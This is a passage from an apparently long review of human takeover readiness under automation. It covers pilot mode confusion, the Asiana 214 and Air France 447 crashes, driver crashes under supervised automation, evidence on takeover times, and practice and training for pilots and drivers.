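| Predict both main mode labels during the takeoff run | 5 of 20 |
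| Recall the height at which go-around mode becomes available | 5 of 20 |
| Name all three ways to leave approach mode | 3 of 20 |
| Explain how the automation controls speed in a VNAV path descent | 9 of 20 |

The first task depends on the 737's autothrottle, which drives the thrust levers forward to takeoff power below 64 knots. A pilot who pulls the levers back at 40 knots must also disconnect the autothrottle, or they will move forward again. Sixteen pilots left out that step. Three of them realised their mistake when the researchers asked about the autothrottle directly. One of the four who disconnected it did not know why the step mattered.

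The pilots only described how they would abandon a takeoff, so some might have corrected themselves if they had done it and felt the levers move. They made other mistakes during the flight. Eight pilots switched on approach mode without first selecting a lower altitude, and were surprised when the aircraft did not start descending. Seven forgot at least once to switch on a mode after entering a new target for it.

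The researchers also simulated a silent failure by cutting off the glide slope signal at about 3,000 feet on the final approach. The glide slope symbol and the flight director bars vanished, but the aircraft kept descending at the same rate. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking straight at the display. The researchers did not time the delays precisely, but they concluded that removing a symbol is a poor way to warn of a fault.

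Pilots can also find it hard to correct their misunderstandings through experience. Sarter and Woods argue that when the display gives little information about what the automation is doing, pilots get few chances to discover that they have misunderstood it. The situations that would reveal the mistake, such as an abandoned takeoff, are also rare. A pilot could therefore fly for years without trouble while holding a false belief about the autothrottle.

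### Asiana 214

In July 2013 an Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 was too high on its approach to San Francisco. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the pilot flying had selected a mode called flight level change, hoping to descend faster. In this mode the aircraft climbs or descends to the altitude set on the panel, which AIN's *Asiana 214* gives as 3,000 feet. The aircraft was already below that, so it began to climb.

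The pilot disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. This switched the autothrottle to HOLD, a mode in which it does not control airspeed. The NTSB found that none of the three pilots in the cockpit noticed the change. All three later told investigators they had believed the autothrottle would maintain the selected approach speed.

The crew nearly corrected the problem by accident. The pilot flying asked for the flight directors to be switched off, and having both off at the same time would have made the autothrottle control airspeed again. But the NTSB found that the monitoring pilot's flight director was back on before the other was switched off.

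The aircraft descended through the correct glide path at about 500 feet, with the thrust levers at idle and a descent rate of 1,200 feet a minute. The monitoring pilot called out "speed" at 90 feet, when the airspeed was 110 knots, and added power too late to prevent the crash. At that descent rate, the crew had about 20 seconds between 500 and 90 feet to notice the falling airspeed on their instruments, even if they had missed the word HOLD.

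The crew missed the mode change, and their belief that the autothrottle would protect them probably gave them less reason to check the airspeed. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the NTSB's probable cause included the crew's inadequate monitoring of airspeed and the flying pilot's "unintended deactivation of automatic airspeed control". The NTSB also listed the automation's complexity as a contributing factor, because Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training had not described it adequately.

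### Air France 447

The crew of Air France 447 knew that the automation had stopped, but did not work out why or what to do. On 1 June 2009, their Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when ice crystals blocked its pitot tubes, the probes that measure airspeed. The Flight Safety Foundation explains that the flight control system rejected the unreliable readings and disconnected the autopilot and autothrottle, as designed.

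The system also switched from normal law to alternate law. These control laws are the rules an Airbus's computers use to turn the pilot's stick movements into movements of the control surfaces, and alternate law gives less protection against leaving the safe range of speeds and attitudes. The pilots therefore had to take over by hand at high altitude, with less protection than usual against mistakes.

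The flight director added to the confusion. Its command bars disappeared when the autopilot disconnected, then reappeared several times, according to AIN's *Final AF447 Report Suggests Pilot Slavishly Followed Flight Director Pitch-Up Commands* (2012). The pilot flying seems to have followed the bars and raised the nose. Their return could have made the guidance seem reliable again.

Air France Flight 447 crashed, killing all 228 people on board. France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, found that the crew's attempts to understand the situation failed within a minute of the autopilot disconnecting, according to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*. Neither copilot called for the unreliable airspeed procedure. Within that minute, their control inputs took the aircraft outside its flight envelope, the range of conditions in which it can fly safely.

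A clearer warning that the autopilot had disconnected would have done little to help this crew. The BEA, quoted by FlightGlobal, attributed the pilot's excessive inputs to the startle and emotional shock of the disconnection, made worse by a lack of training in high-altitude handling. The crew needed to know which information they could trust. In the Asiana crash, by contrast, noticing that the autothrottle was no longer controlling speed might have been enough.

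### Drivers who see an obstacle and still hit it

Drivers also misread which mode they are in, and some have believed the automation was steering when it was off. A driver who knows which mode is active can still expect too much of it. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Victor and colleagues tested whether making drivers watch the road would prevent such overconfidence.

In three test-track experiments, 106 drivers used highly reliable but imperfect automation. After 30 minutes, the vehicle ahead moved out of the lane and revealed either a stationary car or a garbage bag. The automation did not avoid it, so the driver had to. Some drivers had been told explicitly about the system's limits and their duty to supervise it. Reminders kept drivers' eyes on the path ahead and their hands on the wheel.

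Even so, 21 of 76 drivers (28%) crashed while looking at the object. With 76 drivers, the true rate in these conditions could plausibly be from about 19% to 39%. Victor and colleagues conclude that the drivers who crashed saw the threat but did not understand that they needed to act, because they expected the car to deal with it.

The figure does not estimate how often attentive drivers crash on real roads. It combines the stationary car with the garbage bag, and a driver might reasonably think hitting a bag is safer than swerving. People on a test track may also assume that the researchers would not let them get hurt. Even if both explanations are correct, the main finding remains that a system checking only a driver's eyes and hands would have classified these drivers as ready.

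*我曾信任系统,直到它操控着车撞向石墩* (2025), from the Chinese news outlet 上观新闻, describes a driver with the opposite expectation. Kang Lin, who tests driver-assistance systems for a living, was on an elevated road at 90 km/h when he saw a roadworks sign ahead. Most of the character for "slow" had fallen off, leaving a ring of flashing red lights. He had tested enough systems, as few owners have, to expect this one to mistake the sign for a red traffic light, so he put his foot on the accelerator. When the car braked hard, he overrode it almost immediately and avoided the risk of a rear-end crash.

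Average takeover times leave out people who never respond, so collision counts, which Victor and colleagues used, are a better measure of the danger of silent failures. In the meta-analysis by Zhang and colleagues, a takeover request shortened takeover times by an average of 0.6 seconds, but that figure is a poor guide to how many crashes a request could prevent because it has the same omission.

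### Fatal crashes under supervised automation

The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary Vehicles* (2026) includes an unusually detailed record of a driver who failed to respond. On the night of 24 February 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E travelling at 74.7 mph (120 km/h) on a motorway in San Antonio, Texas, hit a stationary Honda in its lane, killing the Honda's driver. The Ford's driver was using BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free supervised automation. Neither the driver nor the car's automatic systems braked or steered to avoid the Honda.

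The road was straight and lit, and the Honda was in view for about 1,300 feet (396 metres). In the table, the last moment for braking was calculated from a deceleration of 5 metres per second squared, and the other entries come from the investigation.

| Time before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 29 seconds | The car warned the driver to look at the road |
| About 12 seconds | The Honda came into view |
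| 8 seconds | The car warned the driver again |
| Last 5 seconds | He looked mostly at the central screen, with brief glances at the road |
| About 3.3 seconds | Last moment when firm braking could have stopped the car in time |
| Just before impact | He looked at the road for 0.2 seconds |

The driver therefore had almost 9 seconds to see the Honda and brake to a stop. The second warning meant he had been looking away continuously for at least 5 seconds, so his eyes were off the road when the Honda came into view. He later said he had been following on-screen directions to a charging station. Shortly before, another driver had changed lanes to avoid the same stationary car.

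In the last 5 seconds, the driver looked at the road for at most 0.4 seconds according to the NTSB's section on the recorded data, or about 1 second according to its analysis. Even the longer total was made up of short glances, which may have been too brief for him to tell that the Honda was stationary. The NTSB considers the growth in the Honda's apparent size the main clue, but six seconds before impact, its apparent width would have grown by only about 3% during a 0.2-second glance.

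Brief glances at the road can be even less useful when drivers don't expect a hazard. The NTSB cites a laboratory experiment in which people briefly viewed road scenes, only 1% of which contained hazards. They missed sudden, obvious hazards 57% of the time. When half the scenes contain hazards, people can detect most of them in less than half a second. A driver on a nearly empty motorway has little reason to expect a stopped car, with or without automation.

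Ford's driver monitoring wrongly classified the driver as attentive in the last 5 seconds. It issued an alert only after a driver had looked away for 5 seconds straight, and a 0.2-second glance at the road reset the timer. A driver could therefore look at the road only about 4% of the time without triggering an alert. A stricter timer might have alerted this driver, but it would not have alerted the drivers in Victor and colleagues' experiment who were already looking at the obstacle.

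The NTSB concluded that the driver was distracted by the screen and relied too much on the automation. There was evidence that he understood the system's limits, so he probably didn't crash because he misunderstood how it worked. He had also responded to warnings earlier in the trip, putting his hands on the wheel within 2 seconds both times BlueCruise switched from hands-free to hands-on mode. This supports the view that people can respond to a clear request, but no system warned him about the Honda. The car's collision warning and emergency braking probably could not handle a stationary vehicle at that speed at night.

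A second BlueCruise crash, in Philadelphia a week later, is weaker evidence about automation because the driver was impaired by alcohol and probably using a phone. She hit a stopped car at 71 mph (114 km/h) in a 45 mph (72 km/h) work zone, and two people died. The road layout let her see the car for at most about 5 seconds. To stop in time at her speed, she would have had to start braking firmly within about 1.9 seconds of seeing it. At the speed limit, she would have had about 5.9 seconds.

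A driver in China had even less time to respond the following year. On 29 March 2025, a Xiaomi SU7 under supervised automation was travelling at 116 km/h when it approached a motorway closure in Anhui province. According to Xiaomi's data, reported by 上观新闻, the car issued an obstacle warning at 22:44:24, the driver took over at 22:44:25, and the car hit a concrete barrier between 22:44:26 and 22:44:28. All three people in the car died.

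This driver noticed that she was needed. According to Carscoops, she steered left and pressed the brake pedal to 31% of its travel one second after the warning. But the warning came only 2 to 4 seconds before impact. At 116 km/h, a car needs 104 metres to stop under firm braking, and after her 1-second response she had between 32 and 97 metres left. 南方都市报's *小米SU7事故后* (2025) reported that the car's emergency braking did not respond to obstacles such as traffic cones and water-filled barriers.

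The driver was using supervised automation, so she was supposed to watch the road without waiting for a warning. Fortune (2025) reported that the system had been on for less than 20 minutes and had issued alerts because she was apparently not holding the wheel. It is unclear whether she had seen the closure before the obstacle warning. The timings come from the manufacturer, and police had not published their findings when 上观新闻 reported on the crash in April 2025. The San Antonio crash is therefore better evidence of why a driver failed to respond.

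### Whether these failures are skill decay

People usually miss a hazard because they aren't paying attention, and attention can lapse within seconds. The San Antonio driver could miss a stationary car while reading a screen without having lost the ability to recognise one. Months of automation could still make such lapses more common by teaching drivers that they can look away without consequences. Practice at steering or braking would probably do little to change that habit.

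Drivers can also fail to act because they don't believe they need to, even if they still know how. Each time the car handles a situation successfully, the driver has more reason to expect it to handle the next one. In Victor and colleagues' experiment, some drivers relied on the car at the wrong moment after only 30 minutes. Some of their trust in the car may have predated the experiment, but half an hour is far too short to forget how to avoid an obstacle.

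Failures to understand are harder to classify. Casner and colleagues' pilots, for instance, often noticed a faulty instrument without identifying the fault. Knowledge can fade, and Lubold and colleagues found signs that pilots who had stopped flying lost some of their knowledge of the automation. But in Sarter and Woods' study, 14 experienced pilots did better on three tasks than six who had just been trained, and the researchers found no major difference on the others. These results don't fit the idea that working pilots mainly forget what they learned in training, because the experienced pilots should then have done worse.

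The comparison group had only six pilots, and the experienced pilots also had more flying hours overall, but the result suggests that many pilots had never fully learned how the modes worked. Mumaw plausibly attributes this to training that covered only the basics of the automation and left pilots to learn the rest on the job, where they got too little feedback to do so.

Skill decay is a more plausible factor in the manual flying that followed these misunderstandings. The BEA found no convincing evidence that the Air France crew's skills for handling such a failure had been "correctly developed and maintained", according to the Los Angeles Times (2012). This could mean that the skills had faded or that the pilots never had them. AVweb reports that neither copilot had been trained to fly the aircraft by hand at high altitude, so at least part of the problem was probably that they had never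 learned how.

Lack of practice also contributed to the Asiana crash. The Flight Safety Foundation notes that the pilot flying had never made a visual approach in a 777 without a glide slope, except in a simulator. The NTSB found that this lack of practice affected how well he managed the descent. His lack of practice helps explain why the aircraft was too high and why he tried to use the automation to correct its height, but not why all three pilots missed the change to HOLD.

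## Whether simulator findings hold in real traffic and service

On public roads, ordinary drivers usually respond to a takeover request within 10 seconds and soon drive much as they normally would. These results are more encouraging than many from simulators, but the road experiments are small and avoid emergencies. Larger datasets from real-world driving mostly cover trained test drivers, or car owners who were required to watch the road.

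### The case against the experiments

Most takeover experiments are very unlike real automated driving, according to de Winter and colleagues. Of the 129 studies in the meta-analysis by Zhang and colleagues, 96% used a driving simulator. Of the reported takeover times, 93% followed a takeover request, so there is very little data on silent failures. Participants drove for a median of only 36 minutes, including practice.

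De Winter and colleagues suspect that researchers choose time budgets of 5 to 7 seconds partly for convenience. With less time, some participants crash, which leaves gaps in the data. With much more time, takeover times vary so widely that conditions are hard to compare.

The paper includes objections from reviewers and colleagues, with replies. One objection is that cars will issue takeover requests more often as the technology improves. The reply is that drivers can't rely on a car that sometimes fails to issue one. This is right about silent failures, but experiments with requests are still relevant to Level 3 cars, which must issue them under UN Regulation No. 157. The shortage of experiments on unwarned takeovers matters more for supervised automation.

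Another objection is that it is useful to know whether 5 to 7 seconds is enough time to take over. The reply is that only a handful of studies tried more than 15 seconds, although such long time budgets are realistic and probably necessary. This is convincing because the UN regulation normally gives drivers at least 10 seconds before the car begins its minimal-risk manoeuvre.

Some researchers called for more takeover studies because research on fatigue was lacking. De Winter and colleagues point to experiments lasting 1.5 to 3 hours in which tired drivers still took over quickly. But people get faster with practice during an experiment, which can hide the effect of fatigue. De Winter and colleagues suggest that studying fatigue-related accidents may require observing everyday driving instead.

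Critics of simulator studies are less convincing when they argue that older research on braking could have supplied many of the same findings. They answer the objection that results depend on context by saying that researchers should then use real automated cars. A middle position is that a simulator may correctly show that holding a phone makes people slower to take over, even if it gives the wrong number of seconds for a real motorway.

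### Test drivers in California

California requires companies that test automated cars to report disengagements. In 2019, Favarò, Eurich and Rizvi analysed reports from 2014 to 2017. Liang and colleagues note that this analysis covered 1,143 takeovers, with average takeover times from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds for the four manufacturers. The overall average was 1.14 seconds, less than half the 2.72 seconds in the meta-analysis.

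The test drivers' job explains much of this difference, because they were already watching the road when the alert came. Google trained its drivers in difficult conditions, including simulated rain, and the companies told test drivers to take over whenever they felt it necessary. Dixit, Chand and Nair (2016), in *Autonomous Vehicles*, examined 652 system failures in Google and Mercedes-Benz cars, for which takeover times averaged 0.83 and 0.84 seconds. Under California's rule, the timing ended when the driver "assumed manual control", which may not coincide with the first deliberate steering or braking input.

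An earlier study cited by Dixit and colleagues measured an almost identical 0.82 seconds for drivers braking in a test vehicle, and about 0.27 seconds more for people in their own cars. The Californian figures therefore look like ordinary reaction times for people who are paying attention. They are of little use for predicting how quickly a customer would take over if they first had to look up from a film and work out what was happening.

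Even trained drivers did not always respond quickly. For Mercedes, the standard deviation of takeover times was 0.90 seconds, larger than the average takeover time, so a few drivers must have taken much longer than the rest. Takeover times rose slightly as each company's cars covered more miles. Dixit and colleagues attribute this to growing trust, but the correlations were only 0.12 and 0.16, and the software was also changing. Manufacturers had to provide takeover times in early versions of the annual report, according to *Automated Vehicle Disengagement Reaction Time Compared to Human Brake Reaction Time* (2019).

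*Exploring the who, what, when, where, and why of automated vehicle disengagements* (Boggs, Arvin and Khattak, 2020) is the largest analysis of the Californian reports. It covers the 159,840 disengagements mentioned earlier and 124 crashes, over 3.67 million miles of automated driving. Humans started about three-quarters of the disengagements. On average, a car disengaged every 23 miles, so test drivers got far more practice at taking over than the owner of a Level 3 car would.

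Drivers may switch automation off for safety, but also because its behaviour embarrasses them or annoys other road users, as *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* points out. Companies also reported very different disengagement rates. Dixit and colleagues give about 1.1 per 1,000 miles for Google and 980 for Mercedes. Google reported a driver's intervention only if safety had required it.

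Google also reconstructed 69 interventions in a simulator and concluded that 13 would have ended in a collision if the driver had not stepped in. That is about one prevented collision every 33,000 miles over the 424,331 miles its cars drove themselves. The estimate depends on Google's own simulation, but it shows that at least some interventions probably prevented collisions. It doesn't measure how often drivers failed to step in when they should have.

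### Ordinary drivers on public roads

To test ordinary drivers safely, researchers often use a "Wizard of Oz" car, which seems automated but has a hidden driver. In *Driver response to take-over requests in real traffic*, Pipkorn, Tivesten and colleagues (2023) gave 30 people four takeover requests each during a drive on public roads. Each request followed 5 or 6 minutes of automation, during which people could do what they liked. Everyone switched off the automation within 10 seconds.

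The true failure rate could still be fairly high despite that record. If each person's four responses were independent, 120 successes would rule out, with 95% confidence, a failure rate above about 2.5%. If each person always responded the same way, there would be only 30 independent observations, and the limit would be nearly 10%.

Drivers also switched off the automation before their attention had fully returned to the road. After 72% of the requests, they looked first at the instrument display, perhaps because the request appeared there. In about 5% of cases, they switched off the automation without having looked at the road ahead (Pipkorn, 2022, *The driver response process in assisted and automated driving*). In the same experiment, drivers took 15 seconds to return to their normal level of attention to the road (Pipkorn, Tivesten and Dozza, 2024, *Driver Visual Attention Before and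 After Take-Over Requests During Automated Driving*). Showing the request on the windscreen might work better.

Other road studies found little lasting effect on driving. Pipkorn describes an experiment on German motorways by Naujoks and colleagues (2019) in which drivers resumed control safely and soon drove about as well as in manual driving. *Drivers' Performance in Non-critical Take-Overs From an Automated Driving System* reports that after-effects were "close to negligible" in San Francisco's rush hour. The study's 20 drivers had no prior training, and Pipkorn thinks this is why they took longer to take over than drivers in the other two studies. They became faster with experience, but most also began doing other things while the car drove. A study of first-time users could therefore underestimate how skilled they will become with the controls and overestimate how closely they will watch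 the road.

People may also respond faster on the road than in a simulator. In a 2017 study by Eriksson and colleagues, takeovers averaged 3.08 seconds in a real Tesla and 4.56 seconds in a simulator, with no distracting task in either condition (cited in Favaro, Eurich and colleagues, 2019, *Analysis of Disengagements in Semi-Autonomous Vehicles*).

In a typical simulator experiment, the takeover request and the hazard appear together, so the seconds a driver spends putting down a phone leave less time to avoid a crash. Pipkorn separated the two on a test track. The vehicle ahead moved aside to reveal a stationary object, as in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, but the driver's car had issued a takeover request about 6 or 15 seconds earlier. No drivers crashed, whereas 28% had crashed in the same situation under supervised automation with no request.

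Drivers on the track took about the same time to switch off the automation whether they had more or less notice, whereas the meta-analysis had found that people take longer when given more time. Pipkorn suggests that drivers in simulators can often see the hazard and wait until it becomes urgent, while drivers on the track could see only the request. The drivers on the track also had to hold down two buttons before they could steer or brake.

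These results suggest that late requests cause many of the rough takeovers seen in simulators. A real car that handed over control just as a hazard appeared might produce them too. Pipkorn's experiment changed both the setting and the timing, so it can't show how much the simulators themselves contributed.

Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues tested eight professional driving assessors in Dutch traffic jams in 2024 (*How should drivers' use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?*). The assessors stayed attentive and took control 43 times without a request from the system. However, the researchers had asked them to monitor the system and say what they were thinking, which would keep almost anyone attentive. The assessors also sat in the back, with a dummy steering wheel and a live view of the road on a screen. The study therefore doesn't show how owners behave when they are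 free to watch a film.

### Customers' own cars

The best recent record of everyday use, *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, covers supervised automation. It includes 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers in 99 car models. About two-thirds involve factory-fitted systems and the rest openpilot, an add-on driver-assistance system. The analysis uses the 6,206 takeovers that remain after excluding turns, lane changes, stops at red lights and unclear cases.

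Of the takeovers with braking or steering, 65.6% began while the automation was still on. The typical gap was 0.08 seconds, probably because touching the brake or turning the wheel often switches the system off.

The danger often continued briefly after a takeover. In 2,031 cases, the car was still gaining on the vehicle ahead when the automation switched off. In 78.5% of these, the time to collision fell lower in the next 5 seconds than it had in the previous 5. Half of the conflicts were over within about 2.1 seconds, and roughly three-quarters within 5. This doesn't mean the drivers made matters worse, since braking takes time to work and the recordings can't show what the automation would have done.

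There is also some evidence that drivers notice when the automation reacts too little. The study modeled how people brake after taking over and applied the model to the moments before takeover. Drivers were more likely to take over when the car was closing on the vehicle ahead faster, relative to the gap, than the model predicted. The effect was real but modest, and adding this difference to a model of when drivers take over improved the predictions only slightly.

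The researchers also reviewed 749 safety-critical takeovers, of which 323 involved closing rapidly on a vehicle ahead. In about 30% of those 323, the system's data on that vehicle were missing, late or inconsistent with the video. So some drivers do catch what may be silent failures. But every recording is of a takeover, so the collection leaves out drivers who never responded. It also lacks the total distance driven under automation, so it can't be used to calculate a rate. Many of the drives came from volunteers who had installed openpilot equipment and probably knew more about automation than most owners.

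For Level 3 cars used by customers, there seems to be no comparable public record of how many takeover requests the cars issued and how drivers responded. A crash-free record from a small fleet would not substitute for one. Suppose 1,000 cars each issue one urgent request a month, and 1 request in 10,000 ends in a crash. The fleet would issue 12,000 requests in a year and still have about a 30% chance of no crashes.

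Asking drivers how their takeovers went would not be reliable either. Favaro and colleagues tested 40 people in a simulator that handed over control on a curve without advance notice. The car drifted out of its lane in 69% of cases, yet all but one driver described their takeover as successful.

### Successful recoveries in aviation

Accident files have the opposite gap to the car recordings, because they contain the takeovers that failed. They therefore can't show how often crews fail. The failure rate is:

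failed takeovers ÷ (failed takeovers + successful takeovers)

Accident files alone cannot show how often crews fail after unexpected autopilot disconnections, because the rate also depends on the total number of disconnections. Suppose 2 crashes follow such disconnections over a decade. The failure rate would be one in 5,000 if there were 10,000 disconnections, but one in 500,000 if there were a million.

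Crews' successful recoveries go largely uncounted, partly because the usual monitoring is designed to detect other events. The airline software in the pandemic study, for instance, flagged only flights that exceeded a set limit, so it would have missed a crew that took over promptly after a fault and stayed within limits. Counting autopilot disconnections would not solve the problem, because pilots also disconnect the autopilot for ordinary landings.

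Voluntary safety reports include some recoveries, but pilots may leave out faults they handled easily or mode errors they corrected before the flight was affected. An airline could count recoveries more accurately by matching each recorded malfunction with what the crew did next and how the flight ended. Trained observers in the cockpit could also note mistakes that didn't change the aircraft's path, although crews may fly more carefully when observed.

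A good count of recoveries would still need to record the conditions of each one. Many probably happen in calm weather with a second pilot helping, so a high success rate could hide poor performance in the rare cases where several things go wrong at once.

### Which way the biases run

Each kind of evidence can make standby capacity look better or worse than it is.

| Evidence | Why people may look better | Why people may look worse |
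|---|---|---|
| Simulator experiments | They expect a request, get practice and are rarely tired | They face no real danger, feel few motion cues and often get a late request |
| Test-driver records | They are trained and already watching | They supervise unfinished software |
| Public-road experiments | They know someone is studying them and face no planned emergency | They may be using the controls for the first time |
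| Owners' recordings | Drivers who never responded are missing | Some dangerous situations began before they acted |
| Accident files | Poor takeovers that did no harm are missing | Successful recoveries are missing |

These biases affect different parts of the driver's job, so they don't cancel out. Simulators may well exaggerate how slowly and roughly an awake driver responds to a timely request, since the road and test-track results are consistently milder. But most of the car evidence probably understates how often drivers miss a silent failure, because test drivers were assigned to look for problems and the owners' recordings include only people who acted. The 28% crash rate on the test track helps correct for this because it includes drivers who did nothing.

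## Whether practice and design can preserve readiness

Practice helps people take over, but mostly in situations like the ones they have practised. Pilots who handle a rehearsed emergency perfectly may struggle when the same emergency appears in an unfamiliar form. Practice also makes drivers faster at responding to takeover requests, but this may help little when the car fails without issuing one. Design can make up for some of these limits, but it has drawbacks.

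### What regulators ask of pilots

US and European regulators both want pilots to keep flying by hand, but they differ over how much they should do with passengers on board. The FAA advises airlines to encourage pilots to hand-fly whole departures and arrivals occasionally, and possibly entire flights. It also recommends practising with different combinations of autopilot, autothrottle and flight director, including none of them. The captain decides case by case, considering the weather, the traffic, the time of day and the crew's experience.

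The FAA also advises against blanket rules, such as a ban on hand-flying at night, and against quotas, such as 10 hours a month, unless scientific evidence supports them. Nobody has a reliable figure for how fast airline pilots lose their skills, so a quota would be hard to justify. But if an airline's managers dislike hand-flying, a policy that merely encourages it may change little.

EASA's bulletin *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025) is more cautious. It notes that the FAA's guidance suggests pilots could hand-fly extensively in normal service, and calls for a careful assessment of the conditions in which they may practise. It encourages hand-flying in training and, "when feasible", on ordinary flights. It says airlines should then use recorded flight data to check whether hand-flying leads to more or larger deviations, and adjust their policies. Neither regulator's guidance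 is binding. The United States also presented a draft of its guidance to the assembly of ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, in *Update on U.S. Flight Path Management Advisory Circular*.

US airlines must train pilots in simulators to hand-fly manoeuvres that include stall recovery, an engine failure on takeoff and flight with unreliable airspeed. The FAA warns that pilots know many such exercises so well that passing them may not show how skilled they are. It suggests less familiar tests, such as hand-flying a visual approach from 20 miles out with no flight director, autothrust or guidance from air traffic control.

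The FAA also wants exercises to run to a realistic end. In one possible exercise, the trim, which sets the nose-up or nose-down position the aircraft holds by itself, starts moving and will not stop. If the examiner ends the exercise once the pilot has steadied the aircraft, the examiner does not find out whether the crew could diagnose the fault, work through the checklists and land.

### Why pilots leave the autopilot on

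Many pilots get little of the practice that regulators recommend. IATA, the airlines' trade association, surveyed 5,650 pilots for its *Aircraft Handling and Manual Flying Skills Report* (2020). Only 36% said their airline allowed and supported hand-flying without limitations. The share was 57% among pilots based in Europe and 13% in the Middle East and North Africa, so a pilot's chances to practise depend heavily on who employs them. Of those who said how often they flew approaches with the autopilot, autothrottle and flight director all off, 53% said never.

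About 37% of the pilots had been reluctant to disconnect the autopilot. Their reasons included fatigue, bad weather, busy airspace and fear of punishment. Some pilots reported that managers used recorded flight data to discipline pilots, and one thought it "better to stay out of trouble and under the radar". EASA recommends monitoring to judge whether hand-flying is safe, so this monitoring can discourage pilots from hand-flying. IATA recommends that airlines use the data without punishing anyone.

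Simulator sessions replace only a small part of the lost practice. About 60% of the pilots who answered said hand-flying took up less than a fifth of their recurrent training, and a typical estimate was 30 minutes per session. One pilot reported four simulator days a year, which at 30 minutes a day would give two hours of hand-flying. A pilot who hand-flew one 12-minute approach a week for 45 weeks would get nine hours.

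The largest gap in hand-flying practice is at high altitude. Only 4% of respondents reported recent hand-flying in cruise, because aircraft there fly with reduced vertical separation and normally have to use the autopilot. Only 18% said their simulator training in hand-flying covered cruise. The pilots of Air France 447 had to take over during cruise.

These percentages describe only the pilots who replied. North America and Africa were under-represented, and more than a third of respondents skipped the later questions. The answers are also a poor measure of skill. About 68% rated their hand-flying as good or very good, but IATA notes that instructors' grades were lower. Gillen found a similar gap among confident pilots in the United States.

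### Familiar drills and unfamiliar emergencies

Pilots who train regularly may still handle an emergency poorly if it differs from the version they practised. For *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events* (2013), Casner, Geven and Williams tested 18 working Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator. All 18 responded correctly to each emergency when it was presented as it is in training. When the researchers presented the same emergencies in unfamiliar ways, the pilots frequently struggled or made critical errors, according to *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), a summary from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society.

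The pilots clearly remembered the correct responses, but they seem to have lacked practice at recognising when to use them, since a pilot in a drill usually knows what is about to fail. Geven argued that pilots have to learn this kind of recognition. With only 18 pilots, a perfect result on the familiar versions is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 15%. However, differences between people cannot easily explain the contrast, because the same pilots faced both versions.

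A controlled trial with 20 airline pilots tested unpredictable practice as a remedy. Two groups spent about half an hour practising engine and rudder failures in a simulated twin-propeller aircraft unfamiliar to most of them. One group knew what would fail and repeated each exercise in much the same form. For the other group, the researchers mixed up the failures, varied their timing and side, and did not say which one was coming. All the pilots then flew a circuit in which one engine lost power and the rudder later lost most of its effect.

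Nine of the 10 pilots with varied practice landed on the runway, compared with 2 of the 10 with predictable practice. Four pilots in the predictable group lost control in the air. Several had added power as the aircraft slowed, which made the imbalance between the engines worse. During practice, however, the varied group had taken longer to identify the failures, so an airline that judged the training by how smoothly the sessions went would have chosen predictable practice.

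The pilots also faced a false airspeed reading, which was unrelated to what they had practised, and the two groups handled it about equally well. Varied practice seems to have taught the pilots who had it how an aircraft behaves with unequal thrust, rather than how to cope with surprises in general. The pilots were tested soon after practising, so the trial doesn't show whether the advantage would last the six months or so between simulator checks.

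Surprise training might also work by keeping pilots calmer. In *Relationships Between Pilots’ Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance*, pilots who were more strongly startled by a simulated event also responded more slowly to a separate listening task. *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress, startle* suggests that varied, unexpected scenarios could reduce startle that comes from fear. The trial offers only weak support for this, because pilots with varied practice reported less surprise at the final failures, but the difference in startle was not statistically significant.

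Zheng, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Test pilot and airline pilot differences in facing unexpected events*, recommend that airline pilots do more manual flying and practise more with unannounced faults. They also suggest that an uncertain change in the surroundings, such as shifting wind, could put pilots under more pressure than a system failure. If so, training that covers only equipment faults would miss some of the hardest takeovers.

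### What practice does for drivers

Drivers respond about a second faster to their second takeover request than to their first, but in most experiments both requests came in the same session. The value of practice on real roads depends on how long the improvement lasts.

*A Longitudinal Simulator Study to Explore Drivers’ Behaviour*, by Large, Burnett and colleagues, spread practice over five consecutive days. Its 49 participants made the same simulated commute each day at the University of Nottingham. Each journey took 30 minutes, and participants brought their own devices to use, according to the RAC Foundation's *Drivers and conditionally-autonomous cars* (2019). The car could drive itself for about 20 minutes of each journey, so a person who always used the automation would have spent about 100 minutes under it over the five days.

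The drivers trusted the car from the outset and turned to their own activities. ITS International's *AV drivers need help for safe handovers, says RAC* (2019) reported that they swerved noticeably in their lane when they got control back. The researchers also tested two kinds of display, one to keep drivers informed during automation and one to help them regain awareness at the handover. Each combination had only about 12 drivers, too few to detect a modest benefit. The high trust on the first day weakens the hope that experience will teach drivers caution, because a week of uneventful journeys gives them no reason to trust the car less.

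Teaching drivers a routine may work better than leaving them to learn from experience. Shaw, Large and Burnett developed one called CHAT, short for "check, assess and takeover", in *Driver Training for Future Automated Vehicles* (2020). They compared two groups of experienced drivers in a simulator. The trained group behaved in a more measured way and better understood what the car could and could not do, according to RoadSafe (2020). The order of the steps matters because many untrained drivers switch off the automation before checking a mirror.

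Berger, Damm and colleagues (2026), in *The role of take-over cue informativity in interrupted take-over requests*, studied how practice changes the value of a clear cue. Forty-five people watched videos of a moving car and pressed buttons to change its lane or speed. Before each change, a cue either showed which one to make or only warned that they would have to act. In half of the trials, they first had to decide whether a string of letters was a real word. This task stood in for a phone ringing just as the driver takes over.

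The specific cue cut the average response time from 628 to 585 milliseconds. The reduction was 50 milliseconds without the interruption and 37 with it. These differences are tiny, since a car at 120 km/h travels only 1.7 metres in 50 milliseconds. Pressing a button after many repetitions is also much easier than a real takeover. The specific cue helped most at the start of the experiment, and its advantage shrank as people practised. This pattern is more useful than the averages because drivers on real roads will nearly always have had little practice.

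### What the car can do, and what it costs

Driver monitoring can change where people look, but this does not always prevent crashes. In experiments by Victor and colleagues, some drivers hit an obstacle they were looking at. Monitoring is more promising against sleep and long glances away, when the driver cannot see the hazard.

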